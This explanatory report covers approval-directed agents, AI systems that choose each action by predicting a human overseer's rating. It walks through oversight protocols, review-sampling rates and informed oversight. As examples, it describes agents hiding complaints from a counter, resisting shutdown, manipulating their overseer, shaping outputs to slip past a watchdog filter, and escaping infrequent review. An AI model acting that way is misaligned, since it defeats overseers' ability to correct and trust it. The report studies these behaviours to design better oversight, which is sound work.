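# Approval-directed agents: AI systems that choose actions by predicting an overseer's rating

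## What an approval-directed agent is

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how a human overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend), first described the design in a 2014 essay, which the website Arbital reproduces as *Approval directed agents*. The essay describes a human called Hugh and a program called Arthur. Before every action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each option after considering it at length, averaging over the possibilities when it is unsure, and then takes the option with the highest estimate.

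The rating in this rule is hypothetical. Arthur uses an approval predictor, a model of how Hugh would rate an action if he had, for instance, a few hours to think about it. Hugh doesn't have to look at the action, so he can oversee many Arthurs. If he couldn't, there would be little point in building Arthur, because Hugh could do the work himself.

The rating also applies to the action itself. An agent that instead tried to collect as much approval as possible over the coming year would have reason to flatter Hugh, or to manipulate his judgement so that he gave higher ratings. Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, explains the difference by whether the present or future Hugh does the evaluating. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is a later scheme of Christiano's for training such agents.) Brainwashing Hugh is a good plan if the agent aims at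 whatever evaluation he eventually gives, but if Hugh as he is today evaluates the plan, it scores badly and the agent drops it. Byrnes compares this to a person who takes pride in being honest and wants the good opinion of an honest friend. Tricking the friend might win that good opinion, but the friend as the person now imagines him would be appalled by the trick, and that is usually enough to rule it out.

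### Reward, feedback and horizon

In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and produces actions, such as a chess move, a message or a line of code. A common way to train one is reinforcement learning (RL). The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary RL as looking for behaviour that maximises the expected sum of present and future rewards. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps that count towards the present action. With a long horizon, an action that brings no immediate reward still gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible.

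The rules of a board game determine the reward, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first.

Either way, the reward may not match what the designers intended. Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, language models trained with RLHF can become sycophantic and tell users what they probably want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues' term for this is a single-step hack, because one flattering answer is enough to earn the reward. A multi-step hack requires at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, an email assistant rewarded for keeping the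 count of open complaints low might create a folder that the counter skips, then move the complaints into it.

RLHF and approval-direction both rely on predicted human judgement, and they are nearly equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. They differ when an agent takes many actions in a row. When training sums ratings over a long horizon, it can reinforce an early action because that action raises later ratings, even if nobody would have approved of it at the time. Under Christiano's rule, the agent chooses each action by that action's own predicted rating.

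### One inbox, two agents

The usual alternative to an approval-directed agent is a goal-directed one, which takes the action it expects to bring about the outcomes it aims at. Christiano put the two side by side about a year after the first essay, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. The goal-directed design needs a utility function $U$, a score for how things turn out. The approval-directed design needs a function $V$, where $V(a)$ is the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider $a$ a good action. Written as rules of choice:

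$$a_{\text{goal}} = \operatorname{argmax}_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\,\right] \qquad\qquad a_{\text{approval}} = \operatorname{argmax}_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,V(a)\,\right]$$

Here "argmax" picks the action with the largest value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's expectation. On the left the agent forecasts the world and scores that forecast, while on the right it forecasts a judgement about the action, so any consideration of consequences affects its choice only through that judgement.

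Suppose Hugh asks an agent to manage his inbox. A goal-directed agent tries to leave as few open threads as possible by evening. For most of the day, it does what an approval-directed agent would do, such as archiving newsletters and confirming a dentist appointment. Christiano expects this overlap because people often decide what should happen next by asking what the end result should be.

The two agents act differently when a supplier has written four times to dispute an invoice. Paying the disputed sum would close the thread, and so would a filter that sends everything from the supplier to spam. Both actions are good as measured by the goal, but Hugh would rate them badly. He would rate a short message asking whether to contest the invoice fairly well, so the approval-directed agent sends that message, and the thread is still open that evening.

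A fair objection is that the goal was badly chosen, since a goal-directed agent whose goal included everything Hugh cares about would also leave the supplier's mail out of the spam folder. Christiano's case rests on how much harder it is to write down such a goal than to score actions. Scoring outcomes correctly in general requires evaluating whole futures, in principle billions of years long, which would take extreme reflection. Christiano argues that to score an action well enough to guide the agent, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. This is still difficult when the agent knows a great deal, but less difficult than evaluating whole futures.

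A goal-directed agent can also do better than an approval-directed one. Suppose an oddly worded reply would win Hugh a large order, for reasons that the software has worked out from years of the customer's mail but that Hugh would never see, however long he thought. A goal-directed agent trying to win the order sends the reply. The approval-directed agent predicts that Hugh would be puzzled and rate it low, so it sends something ordinary. Christiano accepts this limitation, acknowledging that the quality of the decisions is capped by the ability of Arthur or Hugh, whichever is lower. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that look good to Hugh, which may not be the best ones. Christiano proposes making the hypothetical Hugh stronger by giving him more time, computers and assistants, including other approval-directed agents.

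### Correction and shutdown

The main reason to give up performance for approval direction is that designers may make mistakes, and a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to resist having it corrected. The inbox agent can predict that more threads will be open tonight if Hugh switches it off or rewrites its instructions. Actions that keep him from doing so, such as keeping quiet about the spam filter, therefore score well by its goal. The agent only has to predict well enough to foresee what correction would do to the goal; it doesn't need malice or an instinct for survival.

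Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or turn it off. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent whose user has firmly told it to shut down, but which calculates that it would serve the user better by continuing to run. A goal-directed agent could wrongly keep running because of that calculation. An approval-directed agent chooses the action the user would rate higher, which here is shutting down, so the calculation matters only if it would affect the user's rating. The user might make an exception for an extreme case in which the agent has good information, and the agent would then keep running. Christiano considers this correct behaviour because the exception comes from the user's judgement of what the agent knows.

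A more extreme example in the same essay comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. An agent that is uncertain about what its user wants might consider taking the user's brain apart to get the information in it. The plan makes some sense for a system whose goal is to satisfy the user's true preferences. An approval-directed agent needs only to predict that the user would object in order to reject the plan, and almost any model of a person is accurate enough to predict that.

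By this argument, an approval-directed agent is only as corrigible as its overseer's judgements. If the overseer would, on reflection, approve of the agent evading correction, the agent will evade it. Similarly, Christiano says that whether the agent remains approval-directed depends on whether the overseer approves of changes to the way it makes decisions. The design also doesn't explain how a reasoner should doubt its own conclusions, and Christiano grants that it leaves this problem to the overseer.

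Building a machine that really chooses by $V$ is another problem. Arthur might pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh well, and in the 2014 essay Christiano called how to avoid this probably the most important question for later work. A year later, he conceded that writing a dependable optimizer for $V$ could be nearly as hard as the whole problem of controlling AI, but replied that anyone who wants an optimizer for $U$ faces the same difficulty. This is a good answer to someone choosing between the two designs, but it doesn't show that either can be built.

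### What the designers can leave undecided

The other attraction is that the designers have to settle little in advance. A goal-directed agent needs, at least implicitly, a decision theory (a rule for getting from beliefs and preferences to a choice, on which philosophers still disagree in strange cases). It also needs a prior (the probabilities it starts from before it sees any evidence) and some representation of value, perhaps a single number for every possible future, together with a way to handle infinite stakes and tiny probabilities. Christiano worries that errors in any of these could become permanent, a problem known as lock-in, because an agent with a flawed way of deciding would use it to decide whether to repair the flaw.

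An approval-directed agent would still use provisional answers to such questions, but the overseer's predicted rating would override them. If its current decision theory recommends something repugnant, the agent predicts a low rating and does something else. When it helps design a successor, it has no incentive to pass on its own prior, and Christiano expects it to defer to $V$ about which prior the successor should have. It can also help replace its overseer with a better-informed one, provided the present overseer approves and can recognise an improvement.

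The design still fixes from the start who counts as the overseer and what counts as reflection, and Christiano concedes that both are hard to define. Yudkowsky has also described how the abandoned theories could return. A predictor that learns from human judgements might infer that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, define "utility" slightly wrongly, and then endorse something irreversible, such as killing the user. Christiano replies in the comments on Arbital's *Act-based agents* that this would be a comically bad prediction about people, so the question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that. If a machine can miss it, the predictor will have made the commitments that the designers declined to make. The lock-in argument therefore depends on how sound the predictor is in unfamiliar cases. So does Christiano's related claim that the design fails gracefully, with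 a careless overseer producing a lazy agent rather than a hostile one.

### From 2014 to 2026

An earlier framework, TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), also has a learner pursue a human's short-term approval; Taylor and colleagues (2016) made the connection in an early outside discussion of Christiano's proposal. Elaborations of the 2014 essay began in 2015. *Abstract approval-direction* compared the idea with utility maximisation, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* described a trainable version in which an operator with AI assistants scores a small share of the actions, and *Act-based agents* grouped the design with systems that imitate their users or learn their short-term preferences. In 2020 Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training (training with a very short horizon), and a debate followed over whether it prevents long-run scheming at all. In 2022 Alex Turner criticised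 designs in which the agent aims for a high output from an evaluator, which Turner called grader-optimization, and included approval-directed agents with a rich choice of actions among them. Google DeepMind's 2025 experiments with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trained agents on near-term reward together with an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later; Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's essay as having a similar conceptual target. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval signal in one of the MONA test environments with a learned one, and found no reward hacking but far less of the intended behaviour in small pilot runs. Byrnes (2026) rejects Christiano's algorithms for building approval-directed agents but wants to keep the idea, without yet having a way to build one.

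## How a predicted rating becomes an action

To apply the approval-directed rule, Arthur lists the actions open to it, predicts Hugh's rating of each and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Suppose it has three options for dealing with the supplier who disputes an invoice. It expects Hugh to give 0.8 to a message asking whether to contest the invoice. It thinks there is a 30% chance that Hugh, after checking, would side with the supplier and rate payment at 1, and a 70% chance that he would rate it at 0.1, so the expected rating for paying is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. It predicts 0.02 for sending the supplier's mail to spam. The message has the highest predicted rating, so Arthur sends it.

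Arthur's choice depends only on the order of the expected ratings, so he would do the same thing if Hugh halved every rating. But when Arthur is unsure how Hugh would rate an action, the gaps between the possible ratings matter, because he averages those ratings to get the expected one.

An agent can rate every action when it has three options, but not when it writes free text, because a twenty-word reply from a thousand-word vocabulary can take $10^{60}$ forms. It can instead draft a few replies and score those, or developers can train it to produce a highly rated reply directly. In the second case, the agent does not list replies or compare their ratings when it acts, because the search for high ratings took place during training.

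The rule also leaves open how large an action is. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano suggests that Hugh could rate a chess program's decisions about which lines of play to explore, instead of rating the move it finally makes. *Abstract approval-direction* gives each internal decision $i$ its own function $V_i$, which ranks the options at that step just as $V$ ranks outward actions. An agent built this way wouldn't search for actions that Hugh overrates, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. But it can't check every internal step for approval, because working out whether Hugh approves of moving data from one register to another would itself require moving data. At that level, Christiano relies on simple heuristics that programmers or training have selected because they tend to produce approved actions. Goal-directed programs also rely on simple heuristics at their lowest level.

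### What the predictor has to understand

Christiano didn't know in 2014 what a sophisticated AI would look like, so he treated the predictor as a black box and asked what kind of input it could handle. He considered three cases, from easy to hard.

In the easy case, the box can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur asks it how good Hugh would say action $a$ is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur repeats the question for each action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. The overseer can then be strengthened by changing the wording of the question, for example from "Hugh" to "Hugh and two accountants". Current language models can answer such a question with a number, but one would have to test how well that number matches Hugh's real judgement.

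Christiano deliberately limits Hugh to a few hours of thinking because he worries that a person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions is close enough to real life that Christiano doesn't expect Hugh's values or beliefs to change much.

At the other extreme, the box handles only perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". Someone then has to define Hugh, and Hugh's reflection, as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched such definitions and was hesitant about them, but he was somewhat encouraged that he could make any progress in such an unfavourable case. He expected real systems to fall between these extremes, sharing some of our concepts with varying reliability.

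Paul Christiano was least comfortable with the case where the agent, Arthur, learns from labelled examples, $f(x) = y$, and predicts the value for a new $x$. Arthur isn't given a definition of approval. It keeps a probabilistic model of two sequences: what it observes at each time $T$, and the approval $\text{approval}_T(a)$ that each action $a$ would get at that time. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected approval and records the next observation. The overseer, Hugh, can at any time enter a rating for any past time and any action, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur then updates its model.

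If Arthur, the agent, is clever enough, it will eventually work out that "approval" refers to whatever rating Hugh, the overseer, later types in. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward, would work out the same thing about its reward and therefore try to control the typing. Arthur, however, only picks the action with the highest expected rating for the present step. Christiano thought this was much better than AIXI but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high, partly because what Hugh types later can depend on what Arthur does now.

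A small approval-directed agent is easy to build. Christiano had written a function that used a crude heuristic to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The model would also have indicated when to ask him for more examples. Larger agents run short of data, because there is far more data on cause and effect than on what a given user approves of.

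By the following year, Christiano preferred learning from examples. Who the user is and what "on reflection" means are hard to settle in the abstract, but this approach gives a practical answer. The user is whoever supplies the ratings, and reflection is whatever that person did before supplying them. Christiano explains in *Abstract approval-direction* that the drawback is that the reflection has to actually happen. One can ask a predictor that understands language about a Hugh who thinks for a year, but training data has to come from something like a week of work by real people with the AI systems they have.

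### TAMER and COACH

Agents that learn approval from examples are older than Christiano's essay. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent fits a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of the feedback this trainer gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and then follows the rule

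$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action it takes in state $s$. Nothing in the rule adds up future feedback. Knox and Stone's reason is that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects of a move before pressing the key, so the feedback is a direct label on the move. When no key press comes, the agent doesn't update its model, since the trainer may simply have looked away.

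They also found that, unlike most RL agents, this one rarely needed to try actions at random. If the action with the highest predicted feedback is bad, the trainer keeps punishing it until its predicted feedback falls below that of another action, and the agent switches. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about a better action.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines, while the other learning methods in Knox and Stone's comparison had reached five lines or almost none. With more training, some of those methods did much better, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. Christiano later described this limit, in which the overseer's ability caps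 the agent's.

An overseer has to judge actions, and people can often judge play that they couldn't produce. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep neural network to model human feedback and trained agents on the Atari game Bowling with 15 minutes of human input. The agents often outscored the people who had trained them.

TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as a fixed function of the state and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that feedback also depends on what the trainer has come to expect from the learner. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without stepping on green ones, and to rate each step from −50 to 50. The dogs took different routes in the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green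 tiles but wasn't the shortest. Trainers whose dog had previously walked straight through the green tiles gave the first step of the third round an average rating of 9.8. The average was −18.3 if the dog had taken that same route all along, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that such feedback resembles what RL researchers call the advantage,

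$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of carrying on as usual from state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and then carrying on as usual. (Christiano uses $V$ for something else.) The COACH algorithm uses the feedback to adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without first building a model of what the trainer likes.

A moving baseline does no harm to an approval-directed agent if Hugh rates all the options against the same one, because subtracting the same $V^{\pi}(s)$ from each doesn't change their order. It does harm when a predictor pools ratings from different months. In April the agent ignores most of Hugh's mail, so he rates a bare acknowledgement 0.7 because it's such an improvement. By September the agent writes good full replies, which Hugh has come to expect and rates at 0.6. A predictor that uses both ratings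 without adjusting for the change in baseline will rank the acknowledgement first. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a similar failure in a robot trained with TAMER, which unlearned a behaviour as the feedback for it tapered off.

Interpreting numerical feedback is also a problem for COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a deep-learning version in which feedback is only −1, 0 or 1, so it gives only the direction of the next adjustment. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues examined the original algorithm with feedback on policy, reward and advantage. They found that COACH could behave sub-optimally under all three, and proved that a modified version converges for each. An overseer and a predictor also need to agree on what a rating measures, and Christiano's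 advice on this starts from a case where the obvious convention fails badly.

### Rating a doubtful bridge

Hugh's basic instruction is to rate action $a$ above action $b$ if he expects $a$ to have better consequences. If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, Hugh could give the best action 1 and everything else 0, and Arthur would in effect be following orders. Hugh also uses ratings between 0 and 1 because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh will say.

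In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose there is a slow but safe detour. The expected ratings depend on the convention Hugh uses:

| Hugh's convention | Action | Rating if the bridge would hold (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
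|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, the rest 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect utilities | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |
| Best action given what Arthur knew gets 1 | Cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first convention, Arthur chooses the action most likely to be the best one, so it crosses. Crossing has a much higher predicted rating than not crossing because the ratings don't reflect how bad the other 1% of cases would be, and dying is rated the same as arriving late.

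One remedy is to make the ratings reflect how good each outcome is. Christiano recommends a very bad rating for crossing wrongly and only a small penalty for excess caution. On a scale from 0 to 1, that penalty must be less than 0.01, because the detour wins only if $r$ is above 0.99. If Hugh rates the detour 0.9 for being safe but slow, Arthur crosses the bridge. If the risk of collapse were one in ten thousand and Hugh still thought it too high, he would have to rate the detour above 0.9999. When a fatal accident is rated 0, nearly every survivable outcome has to be rated close to 1, and people don't naturally rate like that. Lowering the bottom of the scale to −1 doesn't help, since the detour must then beat 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. If the scale had no floor, Hugh could keep his 0.9 for the detour, provided he rated a collapse below −9.

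The other remedy is to rate Arthur's decision by what it knew at the time. A 1% chance of death to save a few minutes is a bad bet even if the bridge holds, so crossing gets 0 either way. This avoids the crowding at the top of the scale, but Hugh has to know what Arthur believed and set aside his own knowledge. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano lists hindsight among the resources that could make a hypothetical Hugh a better judge, but in the bridge case, hindsight combined with all-or-nothing ratings causes the trouble.

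Christiano thinks that Hugh should probably do both, and that this is easier if he understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. He adds that Hugh should also rate actions in a way that keeps the system robust. In high-stakes cases, for example, Hugh should sometimes approve only of Arthur consulting him, even when Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

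### Asking a person now and then

A learned predictor needs some real ratings, but people can't rate every decision. Byrnes estimates that a useful AI would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, and notes that even one person going about his day considers several plans a second.

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a way to spread limited human attention over many decisions. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. On heads, it consults a person, who gets the relevant context and can answer long after the system has acted. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. As long as the system can't predict the coin flip, this is an ordinary conditional prediction, and the occasional heads provide data to train and test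 the system's predictions.

The overseer can take hours over a decision that the machine made in seconds, and one person can oversee a warehouse full of machines. Christiano gives two reasons why the rate at which people step in can't fall to zero. People who step in only once a century forget what they are supposed to do, and the predictor needs some contact with the overseer to learn from, though perhaps not much. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, without needing many examples of dropped boxes. As a test, Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding at normal speed better predicts the conclusions they reach.

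### The two-learner protocol

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns sampled review into a training procedure. In outline, the system simply takes most of its actions and sends a small random share to the overseer, who scores each in the range $[-1, 1]$. The detailed version has two learning algorithms. A proposes actions, and B looks for faults in them. Both receive a description of the current problem and of what they know about the world. With Hugh as the overseer, each decision runs as follows:

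1. The system asks A for an action. With 99% probability it takes that action and goes on to the next decision.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases it asks B whether to challenge the action. If B doesn't, the system takes the action, gives B a payoff of 0 and goes on.
3. If B does challenge, the system calls Hugh and asks him to score both the action and the challenge.
4. Hugh can start up as many other approval-directed agents as he wants to help him look for faults. These follow the same steps, except that they never skip review in step 1, so B gets a chance to challenge everything they do.
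5. Hugh gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 according to whether the action seems a good proposal, and B +1 or −1 according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system returns to step 1 and asks A for a new action, without having taken the challenged one.

Only a challenged action earns A a score. The procedure leaves unscored actions out of the labelled training data, which makes A choose as though a score were certain to follow:

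$$a^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{score} \mid a,\ \text{Hugh reviews } a\,\right]$$

The predicted rating is conditional on Hugh reviewing the action, so A gains nothing by avoiding review. If an unreviewed action counted as a score of 0 instead, A could raise the expected score of an action Hugh would rate −0.5 just by making him less likely to see it.

The payoffs in step 5 raise the bridge problem again. When the only scores are +1 and −1, the action with the highest expected score is the one most likely to get a good verdict, and A has no way to learn that one bad outcome is a hundred times worse than another. Hugh therefore has to judge whether the proposal was sensible given what A knew. This fits Christiano's wording, since he asks whether it *seems* a good proposal. The finer scores in the outline would better distinguish how good or bad a proposal is.

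B's incentives have the same feature. If B thinks Hugh will uphold a challenge with probability $q$, challenging is worth $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$ on average and keeping quiet is worth 0, so B challenges when $q$ is above one half. If Hugh upheld challenges only when the action would have ended badly, B would not challenge a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse, or even one with a 40% chance. For B to be useful against rare disasters, Hugh has to also uphold challenges to risky actions that would have turned out fine.

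Christiano stressed that the proposal could already be written as code, which was unusual for an approach meant to scale to much more capable systems. Most of the work would be building A and B. He didn't expect the result to match the best existing systems in most domains, partly because Hugh can only score what someone can explain to him. For example, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than having it explain why a particular motor command was right.

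### What a 1% review rate costs and what it misses

Suppose Hugh reviews every sampled action himself. If each review takes five minutes, sampling 1% of actions takes an average of three seconds of his time per action. An inbox agent that takes 1,000 actions a day needs ten reviews, or 50 minutes. At 10,000 actions a day, it needs 100 reviews, which take more than eight hours, a full working day. If each review took three hours, in the spirit of the hypothetical question, those 100 reviews would keep about 38 people busy full time. If B challenges one sampled action in ten and Hugh spends five minutes on each of those alone, the agent that takes 10,000 actions a day needs only 50 minutes of his time.

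In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the agent consults Hugh, the overseer, on a random 0.001% of its actions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would consult him about once every ten days.

Low rates miss rare actions. If the system samples a share $p$ of its actions at random, the chance that it samples none of $k$ occurrences of some bad action is $(1-p)^k$:

| Times the bad action occurs | Chance of sampling none, at 1% | Chance of sampling none, at 0.001% |
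|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.999% |
| 69 | 50% | 99.93% |
| 300 | 5% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% |

At a 1% rate, review will more likely than not miss anything the agent does fewer than 69 times. If the inbox agent sends a supplier's mail to spam once a week, a year will probably pass without any of these actions being reviewed. These figures also assume that B and Hugh notice every fault in the actions sampled for review. If they catch only half, the threshold rises from 69 to 139.

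A may still get an unreviewed action right by generalising from similar cases, as the listener does with the boxes. How reliably it does so depends on the predictor's errors. But sampling gives little protection against an action that does irreparable harm the first time, because in 99 cases out of 100 the system has acted before B or Hugh looks. Christiano similarly argues that overseers can discover and correct attacks on the review process by running it, but only if the attacks aren't catastrophic, and that for some problems even a few failures are too many. A designer could send every action of a dangerous type, such as a large payment, through the stricter version that Hugh's assistants use in step 4, though this would require more reviews.

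### The discarded watchdog

An earlier version of the proposal had a third algorithm, C, which Christiano called a watchdog. Whenever Hugh consulted A or B, he would first run their output through C, a filter slightly less intelligent than either. This was meant to make the evaluation harder to subvert.

Christiano dropped the filter, C, because A and B can communicate with it implicitly through the outputs it is supposed to screen. A more capable system might shape its output so that C lets it pass, in which case C being too weak to plan anything harmful by itself does little to ensure that what reaches Hugh is safe. A weaker filter then has no advantage over B, or another approval-directed agent, in the same role. He noted the change in the proposal as a possible "bad omen of surprises to come". Without C, the protocol relies on B's challenges and on the agents that Hugh consults in step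 4, so its safety depends on whether Hugh and those agents can understand what A is proposing.

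## How an overseer can judge an agent that knows more

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital describes an agent, Arthur, that turns out to be smarter than its overseer, Hugh, expected. Arthur doesn't become dangerous, but it can't use all of its intelligence to make excellent plans. Christiano calls this a serious problem, though one that trial and error can fix. The limit matters a great deal for a system that designs medicines, which people would build to find things they can't find themselves, but hardly at all for an assistant that sorts mail.

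### Raising the cap

Some of Christiano's remedies give the hypothetical Hugh more resources, such as time, computers and assistants. Hugh might spend ten seconds on each email if he answered them himself, but Arthur can predict what he would say after thinking for an afternoon.

Another remedy is to have Hugh rate small internal decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, and Hugh would endorse each one after careful thought, Christiano expects the resulting system to be much smarter than Hugh. Some of its moves may be too subtle for Hugh to understand. Christiano considers this a feature, since it is how the system gets past the cap. But Hugh can't tell from the move itself whether many sound small judgements have added up to a sound large one, so he has to trust that they have.

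Finally, Arthur can help Hugh by suggesting how to define a better overseer, advising him while he rates actions, or acting as the overseer of a more capable successor.

If the predictor learns from real ratings, though, the reflection is limited to what people can do in a week or so with AI help. In *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, Christiano calls it a big open question whether they would then know enough to evaluate the agent's decisions. He sees reason for hope because they may need to know much less than it first appears.

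### Two boxes and a diamond

An overseer who scores actions rather than whole futures needs to know only what the agent knows. Christiano calls this advantage accessibility. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and people could find out which if they reflected for long enough. Hugh, the overseer, doesn't have to find out. He only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given what Arthur, the agent, knows and how long Arthur has to think.

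The argument rests on a standard fact about probability. Let $E$ be Arthur's evidence and $H$ be Hugh's evidence when he gives his rating, and suppose Hugh rates each box by the probability that it contains the diamond. If $H$ includes everything in $E$, and both reason correctly, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,P(\text{diamond in A} \mid H)\;\big|\;E\,\big] = P(\text{diamond in A} \mid E)$$

The left side is the rating Arthur expects for choosing box A, and the right side is Arthur's own estimate of the probability that the diamond is there. Since they are equal, Arthur picks the same box as an agent that simply wanted the diamond.

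Suppose Arthur has weighed the boxes and thinks there is an 80% chance that the diamond is in A. If Hugh sees the weights, he rates A at 0.8. If he also has an X-ray, he rates A at either 1 or 0. Arthur doesn't know which, so he still expects 0.8 on average, and Hugh's extra knowledge does no harm.

Arthur can choose badly when Hugh lacks information that Arthur has. Suppose Hugh never sees the weights, and an old inventory makes him 60% confident that the diamond is in B. Arthur predicts that Hugh will rate A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, so it takes B, even though it gives B only a 20% chance of containing the diamond.

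Hugh can avoid this mistake if Arthur shows him the weights. The argument is harder to apply when Arthur can't explain its evidence. Suppose Arthur has trained on photographs of 10,000 earlier boxes and now picks the right one 80% of the time, but can't explain what it looks for. Giving Hugh the photographs isn't enough, because he would have to find the pattern himself. If he can't, he rates both boxes at 0.5 and Arthur's skill is wasted.

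Hugh could instead rely on Arthur's record and rate the box Arthur prefers at 0.8 because such choices have been right 80% of the time. That restores the equality even if Hugh understands nothing about the boxes. But it also makes his approval depend on past results, and it works only where someone has opened enough similar boxes. Arthur would have no such record for a drug whose side effects take thirty years to appear, so Hugh would have to either trust Arthur without one or give up whatever Arthur has discovered.

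Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and has to evaluate a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor can't evaluate this plan because they don't know what the phrase means. An AI that judges its plans with a learned copy of the supervisor is therefore limited by what the supervisor understands. Byrnes calls this loss of ability an alignment tax, and doubts that Christiano's proposals avoid it.

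A commenter on Byrnes's post replies that the AI did not start out with this concept, so either the concept is nonsense and the supervisor should reject the plan, or the AI built it from other concepts that may be easier to understand. This answer is reasonable for most of science, which people learn from textbooks one concept at a time, but less convincing for the photographs, where Arthur may have no intermediate concepts to teach.

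### Informed oversight

Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer access to what the agent knows about its own action. The Arbital page *Informed oversight* describes it as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and to other approaches based on reinforcement learning. In this report's terms, Arthur produces an output $y$ with true value $U(y)$ to Hugh, and Hugh rates it $R(y)$. Arthur has the right incentive if $R(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to Arthur, which roughly means that Arthur can't predict where the rating will be wrong. The equality for the diamond is an example of this condition.

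An overseer can fail this condition even when it is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have thought of something the overseer didn't. Suppose a sudoku puzzle has many solutions and Hugh wants part of one. Arthur solves the whole puzzle and gives him a few of the numbers. Hugh can solve the puzzle too, but most of his solutions won't match Arthur's numbers, so he can't tell whether those numbers belong to any complete solution.

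In another example, Hugh wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but he can't detect them, so he has to give every cat picture the same score. If the score is high, he rewards Arthur for pictures with messages, and if it is low, he fails to reward Arthur for clean ones.

A comment on the page points out an easy remedy for the sudoku problem. Arthur can show the full solution, which Hugh can check in a minute, and Hugh can refuse to reward partial solutions that come without one. A short proof can also show that a picture contains a message, but Arthur has no short proof to offer when it doesn't. The commenter expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is getting the agent to reveal the arguments against its own action.

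If Arthur both chooses the action and earns a reward for disclosing damaging information, it will choose actions that give it a lot to disclose. Christiano's two-learner protocol avoids this by rewarding a separate fault-finder, which has no influence over the action. But the fault-finder may miss a fault if it doesn't know the reasoning of the learner that proposed the action.

Hugh could inspect Arthur's thought process along with its output. He would then have all of Arthur's information, but he would need to understand something about how Arthur's mind works to use it. *Informed oversight* calls for a more general solution that makes only weak assumptions about how the agent thinks, but doesn't offer one.

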